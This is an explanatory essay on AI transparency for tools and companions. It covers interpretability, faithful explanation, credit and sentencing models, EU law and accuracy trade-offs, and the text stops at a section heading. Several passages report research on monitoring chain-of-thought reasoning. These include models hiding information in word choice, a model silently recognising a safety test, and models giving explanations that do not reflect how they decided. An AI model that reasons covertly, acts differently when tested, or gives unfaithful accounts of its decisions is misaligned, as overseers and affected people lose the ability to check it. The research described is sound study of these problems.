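# When AI Systems Should and Should Not Be Transparent: Tools and Companions Compared

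## What do interpretability and legibility mean, and for whom?

Transparency is the general term for making something about an AI system available to someone: that it is a machine, whom it serves, what it records, why it gave an output, or how it works inside. When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, an applicant whom the bank turns down wants to know what counted against her and whether the bank had its facts right. The loan officer, who sees hundreds of scores a week, wants to know when to distrust one. A woman living alone who talks to a company's chatbot every evening may have no decision to contest. She might want to know whether anybody reads the conversations, whether the program will keep what she typed, and whether its maker designed its warmth to keep her paying, though she might prefer not to know some of this.

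The bank's model is an example of tool-like AI, a system that people use to get a task done. The chatbot is companion AI, a system that people use for company, affection or emotional support. Both terms describe how a system is used, since the same language model can fix a spreadsheet and talk with someone about their divorce. Whether the two uses exclude each other is disputed. They differ mostly in what the person relies on the system for and in how far the person attributes human thoughts, feelings or motives to it, which is called anthropomorphism.

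### The vocabulary

The terms in this field overlap heavily. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. Lipton sorted these into two groups: transparency, which in this narrow sense concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from the model without necessarily explaining its mechanism. People use "transparency" far more broadly in public discussion, so the narrow idea is better called interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand the internal process by which a system produces its outputs.

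Lipton's strictest test of interpretability is whether a person could take a model's inputs and parameters (the numbers set by training) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Some credit scoring comes close to passing. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has reported using logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason for choosing it. The method takes facts such as a borrower's debt ratio, the average age of their accounts and their number of late payments, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. But Lipton points out that even models with a simple form, such as a linear model with enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

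Legibility is how easily a given audience can follow what a system shows or does, whether or not this accurately reflects its inner workings. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score the legibility of a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as working before its answer, from 0 to 4. Text gets full marks if the person who asked the question could follow it unaided, in the language they asked it in. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, occasionally switched to Chinese, which lowers its score even though a Chinese reader could have followed the text easily. Text can also count as legible when its reasoning is confused or has no bearing on the final answer.

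An explanation is a statement or display meant to tell someone why a system gave a particular output. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced that output. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, also requires that a faithful explanation hide no important details, and compares this standard to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth. Weller acknowledges that a more faithful explanation may be harder for its audience to understand.

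A model's written reasoning can be legible without being faithful to how it reached its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model proposed traits that might sway the decision and wrote two versions of each application, one that brought out the trait and one that removed it. The researchers counted how often the decision flipped between versions and how often the written reasoning cited the trait as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both justifications read sensibly and relied on the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a weakness outweighed by good credit in the approval. Neither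 gave religion as a reason. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, appears in both studies. Emmons and colleagues measured the legibility of its written reasoning at 99.9% on hard exam questions that it had answered correctly. Arcuschin and colleagues found that it approved loans 2.8 percentage points more often when the application presented the borrower as a woman, mostly without mentioning the borrower's gender. These results are compatible because the studies used different tasks and measured different properties. The effects are small, and the researchers caution that some may come from side effects of the rewording and that a shift in decisions does not by itself establish discrimination.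 An applicant could not detect such a shift from one well-written refusal, because it only shows up when someone compares hundreds of paired applications.

### Five things to make visible

Someone who asks for transparency could mean any of five things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides mean different things.

The plainest fact to disclose is that the system is a machine. This is hardly in question with a loan score, but it is with a voice on the telephone or a sympathetic stranger in a chat window. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

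Transparency also covers whose interests the system serves, what its developers trained it to maximise, and what it records. A lender's model predicts repayment for the lender's benefit. The developers of a companion chatbot may have trained it for high ratings, long conversations or the user's well-being, and one pleasant evening's chat would give the woman using it little basis for telling which. For the borrower, the question of records concerns the data in the file, while for the woman it concerns months of confidences, who can open them, and how long the company keeps them.

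The remaining two questions concern the computation. The first is why the system gave this output, which the refused applicant wants to know and an explanation is supposed to tell them. The second is more general and asks how the system works inside, including how it behaves over all inputs. Researchers call an answer to the first question *local* and an answer to the second *global*.

A company could publish a page of text to disclose that its product is a machine, what it trained the product to do, and what it stores, because people in the company already know these things. But often nobody, including the developer, knows why a language model gave a certain reply.

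### What there is to see in a language model

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens so far into long lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters, first to improve its predictions on a vast body of text and later to produce answers that feedback rates as better. The model develops its own strategies during training, and these, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Nobody writes rules for what the model should say about divorce or debt ratios, so developers can't look up a line of code to explain why a chatbot tells its user that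 it is glad to hear from her.

The chain of thought seems to offer a way round this. Every token a model writes becomes input for the next step, so the model can use the text to work out its answer, much as a child uses digits jotted beside a long sum. On hard enough problems, it may not reach the answer without doing so. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways the text can fail to show how the model reached its answer. The model may have settled on the answer before writing the reasons. It may need the extra steps of calculation, but write words that reflect little of what it calculates. Or the choice and order of words may carry information in a code that no human reader would notice.

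The chain of thought is also becoming a poorer guide in the newest models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that it is harder to catch misbehaviour by monitoring the model's written reasoning. It also reported that the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still found its chain of thought legible. Davies and Bearman therefore propose that developers report readability and faithfulness as separate scores.

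Researchers can also look at the lists of numbers themselves, which they call activations. Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. The explanation was clear, but the model had not used that method. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own.

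Reading a model's activations used to take specialists hours for even a short prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn them into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. Some descriptions contain information that never appears in the model's own writing. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that the model had registered the situation as a test, though its own text never mentioned one.

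Such readings are themselves explanations, and somebody has to check whether they are faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the method, acknowledges that nothing in the reward requires the sentences to be readable or true. The researchers therefore tested whether editing a reading would change what the model wrote. They took a reading in which the model seemed to plan a rhyme on "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted the edited text back into numbers and fed the difference into the model. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, so the sentences do capture something the model uses. But they also contain inventions, such as a quoted phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

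### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the lack of transparency to a given person. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it: companies and states keep things secret, most people lack the expertise to read code or statistics, and machine-learning systems are too complex for even experts to understand. Each source needs a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, but it doesn't help a borrower who can't read a table of regression weights, though a regulator's statistician could read the table easily if the lender handed it over. Complexity can be addressed only through research or by using a simpler model. Often more than one source is present. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to keep the raw chain of thought from the public, including that rivals could train their own models on it. A user who did get hold of it would still have to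 ask whether it was faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to a particular person. A process is *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to them if, given their nature, they could never know them all. Secrecy and inexperience produce the weaker kind of opacity, which can be temporary. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. Large language models seem to be essentially opaque for the same reason.

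Whether a system counts as opaque depends on what is "relevant", which Humphreys lets vary with the kind of process. If every multiplication is relevant, a language model will always be opaque to humans. But a rejected applicant may need only the two or three facts that led to the rejection, and an engineer tracing a fault may need only the faulty component. A system can therefore be opaque as a whole and still open enough for the question at hand. According to a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense too, and physicists went on using simulations whose workings they could not survey.

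### Who the explanation is for

If what counts as enough depends on the question, it matters who is asking. Weller lists eight purposes that transparency can serve, which fall into groups by the explanation's intended audience.

| Audience | Purpose | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | See what works badly, then debug or improve it | Society broadly |
| User | Predict what the system will do in unforeseen circumstances, and build trust in it | Society broadly |
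| Affected person | Check one decision and challenge it, as with credit or a criminal sentence | Society broadly |
| Expert auditor | Trace a decision in detail, especially after an accident, and settle who is liable | Society broadly |
| Expert auditor | Monitor and test the system against safety standards | Society broadly |
| Society | Understand the technology's strengths and limits, and get past a reasonable fear of the unknown | Society broadly |
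| User | Feel comfortable with an output and so keep using the system | Deployer |
| User | Take some action, such as buying a recommended product | Deployer |

Weller has no separate entry for the affected person and calls that person a "user" too. The distinction matters because a loan officer who operates a scoring model needs a different explanation from the applicant who lives with the result. For the purposes that benefit society, Weller also requires explanations to be faithful. Trust illustrates why, since a user needs calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. An explanation that raises trust beyond that point encourages over-reliance, which means following the system's output when it is wrong.

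For the last two purposes in the table, the explanation is addressed to the user but serves the interests of the company that deploys the system. The company profits if the user stays or buys, so the explanation succeeds if it produces that behaviour, whether or not it informs the user. Weller illustrates this with a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had researchers ask to jump the queue at a library photocopier. 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The favour was small, and people may well consider reasons more carefully when a mortgage is at stake. Even so, deployers have an obvious use for explanations that reassure users without informing them, and a deployer that gives only faithful explanations can still choose, from the many available, the one most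 likely to make the user stay or buy.

The woman with the chatbot is exposed to this in a way the loan applicant is not. Suppose she asks why it wanted to know about her day, and it replies that it enjoys hearing from her. This reply gives her an explanation and also makes her more likely to come back tomorrow. She has no refusal letter to contest and no auditor to send the reply to, and she can't tell from the reply alone whether it faithfully describes why the chatbot asked.

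## When does a tool have to be explained, and when is testing enough?

A bank can defend a loan model by showing how it arrives at its scores, or by showing that the people it scored well repaid their loans. Evidence of repayment comes from testing, in which developers set aside cases whose outcomes they already know, run the model on them and count its mistakes. They don't need to understand how the model works to do this. People accept many things because of a good record, so anyone who also demands an explanation needs a reason. Critics of opaque tools argue that tests miss some faults, that people cannot contest a decision without knowing how it was made, and that secrecy often benefits whoever chose it.

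### Faults that get through the tests

A well-known example is a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow. Sameer Singh, Marco Ribeiro and Carlos Guestrin, who published the experiment in 2016, deliberately picked training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, because they wanted to see whether people would notice the fault. Two retellings make the fault sound like an accident. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a news item from the university where Singh taught, relates that one of his students built the program in a few hours and that it seemed to work at first. DevClass, a technology news site, reports that it scored better than expected but was "effectively cheating". The example shows how such a fault can hide, but not how often one does.

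Testing can miss this fault because test cases usually come from the same source as training cases. If the wolves in the test photographs also stand in snow, a model that only detects snow will pass. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an unplanned case in which a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and referred to the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to be moved, so the word helps predict illness in one hospital's records but may be misleading in a hospital with different equipment.

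The pneumonia case is harder because the pattern in the data was real. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But it had learned to rate asthma patients as low-risk, because they had died less often than other patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that this was because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that acted on the rating would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The team found the problem because a rule-based model, trained on the same records, contained a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk. They could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned, so they preferred a simpler, less accurate model.

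Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have helped. Asthma patients in those records had also survived, so the test would have counted the network's low ratings as correct.

The philosopher Alex John London, who defends opaque tools in medicine, draws a different lesson. He argues that the network correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who can safely go without that care. Hospitals should therefore validate a model for the exact decision it will inform and, before deploying it, run trials that measure what happens to patients. London is right about the error, and a trial would probably have exposed it. But the trial might have done so through the deaths of asthma patients, whereas the researchers who read the rule could spot the error just by knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

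Testers can also find a hidden fault if they vary the right thing. Scientific American describes an early driving network, built by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Dean Pomerleau, that went wrong at a bridge. Pomerleau tested its responses to many different images and found that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside. He would have had no particular reason to look if the network had not failed at the bridge. Good test results are enough to rule out such faults only when the test cases resemble the conditions of use, including rare ones, and the outcome in the data is the one users care about.

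### A score that nobody can argue with

A model's average accuracy is little help to an applicant a bank rejects, because she needs to show where the model went wrong in her own case. The most famous dispute over this concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to predict whether someone will be arrested again.

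Staff enter more than 130 factors by hand to calculate a COMPAS score. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common and have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. If each of 130 entries independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a form would have about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. A defendant who spots a wrong entry still cannot show that it changed the score, because the company keeps the formula secret. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison with a COMPAS score in his file, and he argued that the secrecy denied him due process. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required reports with such scores to carry a warning to judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

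Judges have the same difficulty. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to add that in, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The news organisation ProPublica couldn't see the formula, so it built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin thinks this inference was unsound because age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so an imitation can reproduce the scores by using race even if the original never does. An outsider can't tell whether COMPAS itself depends on race beyond these correlations without seeing the formula.

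COMPAS is opaque because the company that owns it keeps the model as a trade secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company published it. CORELS, a learning algorithm that Rudin's group works on, searched data from Broward County in Florida for the best short list of rules and found three. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On the Broward data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms. The rules may be unfair, but because people can read them, a lawyer could object to a judge that the first one counts against a teenager for being male.

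Nobody has a clear way to make money from three published rules, and Rudin sees a conflict of responsibility here. The company that sells a complicated secret score gets paid whether or not a particular score is right, while the prisoner with the mistyped form may serve extra years. Companies also say secrecy keeps people from gaming the score. Some may be sincere, but this argument deserves scrutiny because secrecy also protects their income.

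### Planning around a hidden rule

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that a tool's opacity can wrong people even if the tool makes no hidden errors, treats groups fairly, and comes with a right of appeal. In the paper's thought experiment, everyone who applies for a government job fills in a questionnaire, and a system called GOV-1 uses the answers to choose whom to hire. GOV-1 chooses better than any team of humans or rival program. Applicants can have their case reconsidered by other means, and the government answers for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to work on her grades, go abroad for a year, or stay in the student union.

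Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. A factor causally explains an outcome if changing that factor alone would change the outcome or its probability, so people who know the causes of a decision know what they could do about it. People shape their lives by preparing for important decisions, and they cannot prepare if they do not know what counts. Vaassen therefore argues that hiding the causes of life-changing decisions undermines people's autonomy, and with it their responsibility for how things turn out, since a person who had no idea how to qualify can hardly be blamed for failing to.

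Under Vaassen's standard, the student needs to know the patterns that hold up across many cases, for instance that almost nobody without a degree gets a job. She doesn't need to know what GOV-1's individual nodes do. An auditor could find these patterns by varying the questionnaires and recording the results, without opening the system. Rudin doubts whether this kind of summary is enough. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, because that is the smallest change that flips the result. But the smallest change depends on the person, and someone else might find it easier to get a better-paid job. Vaassen accepts this and concludes that people need a range of realistic options, though it is an open question whether lenders and employers could provide one.

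The argument is strongest when the person can act on what she learns. It supports explaining a loan refusal or a hiring decision much more than explaining how a network read a scan, because a patient can't prepare for a scan the way people prepare for an application.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In 2022, Vaassen followed the sceptics, who read it as a vague right that a company could avoid by putting a human somewhere in the process.

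The EU's Court of Justice has since read the law more strictly. In December 2023 it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. This ruling closes much of the gap that worried Vaassen. In February 2025 the Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Vaassen asks for. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does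 not meet it.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court did not reject that defence outright, but it held that a company cannot decide for itself whether the defence applies. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. A member state may not decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority.

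Rudin complained in 2018 that European law did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court's phrase about principles "actually applied" implies that an explanation must be faithful. It is still unclear how a company should demonstrate this for a model its own engineers do not understand.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. The systems must keep logs and allow human oversight. The draft that Vaassen examined gave the people affected little beyond notice that an AI system was involved. Under Article 86 of the adopted text, a person whom a decision seriously harms can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful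 explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. It does not cover systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product such as a medical device, so a patient whose scan was misread by such a device generally has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems built into products is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards that companies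 can follow to show that they comply. An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 therefore has a stronger case under data protection law.

Neither law forbids opaque models. A lender may use one if it can properly explain the decision to the applicant, and a hospital may use one if its doctors can interpret the output well enough to use it appropriately.

### The case for testing alone

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that opacity is the real problem. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes her article *Against Interpretability* under the same title. She argues that people who call for interpretable systems rarely make clear whether they want to understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the prediction. Krishnan stresses that explaining what caused a prediction can fail to justify it. If someone asks a colleague why she gave a certain answer, and she describes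 how her neurons fired, her description is true but doesn't justify the answer. Tracing an input's path through a neural network may also fail to justify the network's prediction.

Krishnan adds that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as reliability or freedom from discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues is a good example, since they found the skewed decisions by testing and could not have relied on the models' written reasoning. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability, but on this argument anyone who demands an explanation must say what it is for and why testing could not achieve the same thing. Contesting a decision meets that requirement fairly easily. Zerilli (2022) gives challenge and appeal as examples of why a person may need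 to know how a decision about them was reached, and they cannot learn that from a model's average error rate.

London argues from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although the reason it works remains uncertain. Yet theories that seemed to explain a treatment have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from coming back, and they gave up that belief only when clinical trials showed otherwise. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. If a simpler model is less accurate, some patients will die as a result. Without assurance that other benefits make up for this,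 a blanket preference for simple models is therefore "simply a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote and later reverse in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

Patients may well care more about accuracy than interpretability. The Vector Institute's *Machine Learning Interpretability* paraphrases a hypothetical by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in which a patient must choose between an opaque machine surgeon that cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

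Defenders of opaque tools also complain of a double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, yet we still consult doctors and judges. A hiring committee may tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing, but it doesn't describe what happened in its members' brains. On this argument, the same kind of explanation should be enough from a machine.

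The charge holds against anyone who wants a complete account of a model's workings, but not against Vaassen, who would hold a secretive committee to the same standard as GOV-1. Society may also be less accepting of opaque human decisions than it appears. Judges have to publish reasons that an appeal court can check, and employers who refuse to give reasons can be taken to a tribunal. A judge's published reasons may not reveal what actually led to the decision, but they commit the judge to an argument that others can challenge.

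Hatherley and colleagues point out that London's comparison with drugs is a stronger argument against banning opaque tools than against preferring interpretable ones. A hospital choosing between two equally good drugs would have some reason to pick the one it understood. The drugs in London's examples were also accepted because they helped patients, while many medical AI systems have only been shown to predict well on stored data. London accepts this and calls for trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients.

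### Does an interpretable model still cost accuracy?

Hinton's example of the patient and London's argument both depend on the opaque option performing better. Rudin denies that it generally does. Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have natural meanings, such as age or debt. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Once the team had corrected these, the most accurate models were simple ones.

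Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second one to explain it. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and the user does not know which, while one that matched it perfectly would make the original unnecessary. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can still improve the accuracy of doctors and AI working together. Rudin wants lawmakers to consider banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

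Most of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models, which are a more flexible relative of the credit scorecard. In place of a scorecard's fixed weights, an additive model learns a curve for each fact about the borrower, reads a number off each curve, and adds the numbers up:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(age of accounts) + …

An analyst can plot each curve in an additive model and see, for example, that more debt hardly matters up to some point and then matters a great deal. Some versions add surfaces for pairs of facts, such as income and debt. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

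This supports Rudin, but opaque models have improved too. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 across 49 datasets for TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and has long been a standard choice for tables, scored 0.828. XGBoost is also hard to interpret, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the performance lost by using an interpretable model. But it suggests that an additive model that only matches boosted trees may now be a few points behind the best available.

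Researchers are also trying to close the gap by making neural networks easier to interpret. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable network matched XGBoost on two datasets and scored slightly lower on three others. It also beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so using those models had meant losing some accuracy. The losses in these comparisons are mostly small.

Some models that count as interpretable are still hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that leading additive models with pairwise terms learn surfaces so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against what is known about the subject. Koike forced each surface into a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, the result was about as accurate as a standard additive model and approached the accuracy of the versions with irregular surfaces. So a lender may lose a little accuracy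 by choosing a model that an analyst can check over one that an analyst can only plot.

Interpretable models can also take more work to develop. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as repay or default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of the dataset did not help predict which would perform best. A developer therefore has to try several. Methods that look for especially compact models also took much longer to train. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

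All of this concerns data in tables. Where data are plentiful, as with images, deep neural networks generally perform best, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, for example by having the network compare a new image with earlier cases, and Hatherley and colleagues cite several studies in which such designs worked. But a radiologist who sees which earlier scan the network matched to a new one still does not know how it computed the similarity. There is no additive model that could replace a system that reads and writes ordinary language.

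### When the less accurate tool does more good

Hatherley and colleagues grant the loss of accuracy for the sake of argument. They reply to London that a more accurate model does not necessarily benefit patients more, because doctors decide whether to act on its output. Doctors may ignore a tool they do not understand, even when it performs well, and people with expertise of their own are especially prone to this. If so, the extra accuracy does not help the patient. Some doctors also do not need the highest accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which certain pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then examine themselves. Preferring the accurate black box without considering how doctors would use it could also be a lethal prejudice.

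A hypothetical example shows how the sums could work out. Suppose that an opaque model errs in 5% of cases, and that the doctors using it catch 10% of its errors, because they have little to check it against. An interpretable model errs in 8% of cases, but the doctors can see what it relied on and catch half of its errors. Out of 10,000 patients:

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
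| Errors by the model | 500 | 800 |
| Errors the doctors catch | 50 | 400 |
| Errors that reach patients | 450 (4.5%) | 400 (4.0%) |

The less accurate model leaves fewer patients with a wrong result. In general it does so whenever

e_I × (1 − c_I) < e_O × (1 − c_O),

where e is a model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that doctors catch, and the letters I and O stand for interpretable and opaque. With the figures above, the two models come out equal when 8 × (1 − c_I) = 4.5, which gives a catch rate of 43.75%. If doctors catch less than that with the interpretable model, the hospital should prefer the opaque one.

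The result is sensitive to every number. If doctors caught 20% of the opaque model's errors instead of 10%, both models would leave 4.0%. If the interpretable model erred in 5% of cases, as Rudin would expect for many kinds of tabular data, any catch rate above 10% would give it the advantage. The example also assumes that doctors never overrule a model that is right. The interpretable model is right about 9,200 patients, and it would lose its advantage if its explanations led doctors to overturn just 50 more correct results than they would with the opaque model.

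The share of a tool's errors that doctors catch matters as much as how often the tool is wrong. A benchmark can't measure this, so someone has to test the tool with real doctors and realistic cases. Explanations may not help doctors catch more errors, since people sometimes follow a bad recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation. Hospitals would also need to weigh errors by how much harm they do. A tool whose uncaught mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary follow-up scans may be better than one that makes fewer mistakes but misses tumours.

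An explanation may also teach doctors something, a benefit the table does not show. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, agree that a hospital can establish whether a model is reliable and fair by testing alone. But they imagine a doctor who disagrees with a model's choice of treatment, sees that the model took the patient's ethnicity into account, looks into it, and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. If she had deferred to an opaque model, this patient would have done just as well, but she would not have learned about the risk for future patients. Lim and colleagues treat this learning as one of several reasons to want an explanation, and think a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

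It also matters whether a doctor is involved. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act on their own, but not for unexplained medical AI as a whole. Without a doctor, nobody can use an explanation to catch errors in individual cases, so the formula above favors the more accurate model, but it assumes that the error rates are known. If a system had learned something like the asthma pattern, its measured error rate would be misleading, and without a doctor the problem might go unnoticed until patients were harmed.

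The loan applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation than the patient. For tabular data like hers, the bank can usually find an interpretable model that performs nearly as well as the best opaque one. She can change some of the facts that count against her, she may have to contest the ones that are wrong, and European law entitles her to an account of how the lender used her data. The bank would therefore need a large and well-documented gain in accuracy to justify a model it can't explain to her. A hospital choosing a network to read scans has weaker interpretable alternatives, and its patients mainly want the right diagnosis. If trials at similar hospitals have shown that patients do better when doctors use the opaque network, the hospital has good grounds to use it, provided it rechecks the results whenever its scanners, patients or treatments change.

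## Can an explanation make people use a tool worse?

The hospital example was based on the assumption that doctors catch more of a model's errors when they can see what it relied on. Researchers have put people in roughly that position many times, and often the explanation did not help them catch errors, or made them miss more. One likely reason is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. A loan officer might read three sensible sentences about an applicant's debts, but the system can produce such sentences whether or not its score is right. If they make her trust the system more, she will accept more of its advice, both good and bad.

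Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. People therefore tend to trust more explainable systems somewhat more, but the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

### Two errors that trade off

A person who takes advice from a tool can over-rely on it, by accepting advice that is wrong, or under-rely on it, by rejecting advice that is right. Someone who accepts everything never under-relies, and someone who rejects everything never over-relies, so researchers have to count both errors. For a yes-or-no decision,

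accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w),

where p is the share of cases in which the tool is right, a is the share of its right recommendations that the person accepts, and w is the share of its wrong ones that the person accepts.

Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept any recommendation, so that a and w both rise by d. Accuracy then changes by p × d − (1 − p) × d, which equals (2p − 1) × d. If the tool is right 80% of the time and d is 10 percentage points, people accept eight more good recommendations and two more bad ones in every hundred cases, so accuracy rises by six percentage points. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would count the explanation as a success, even though people had learned nothing about when to doubt the tool.

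### The early experiments

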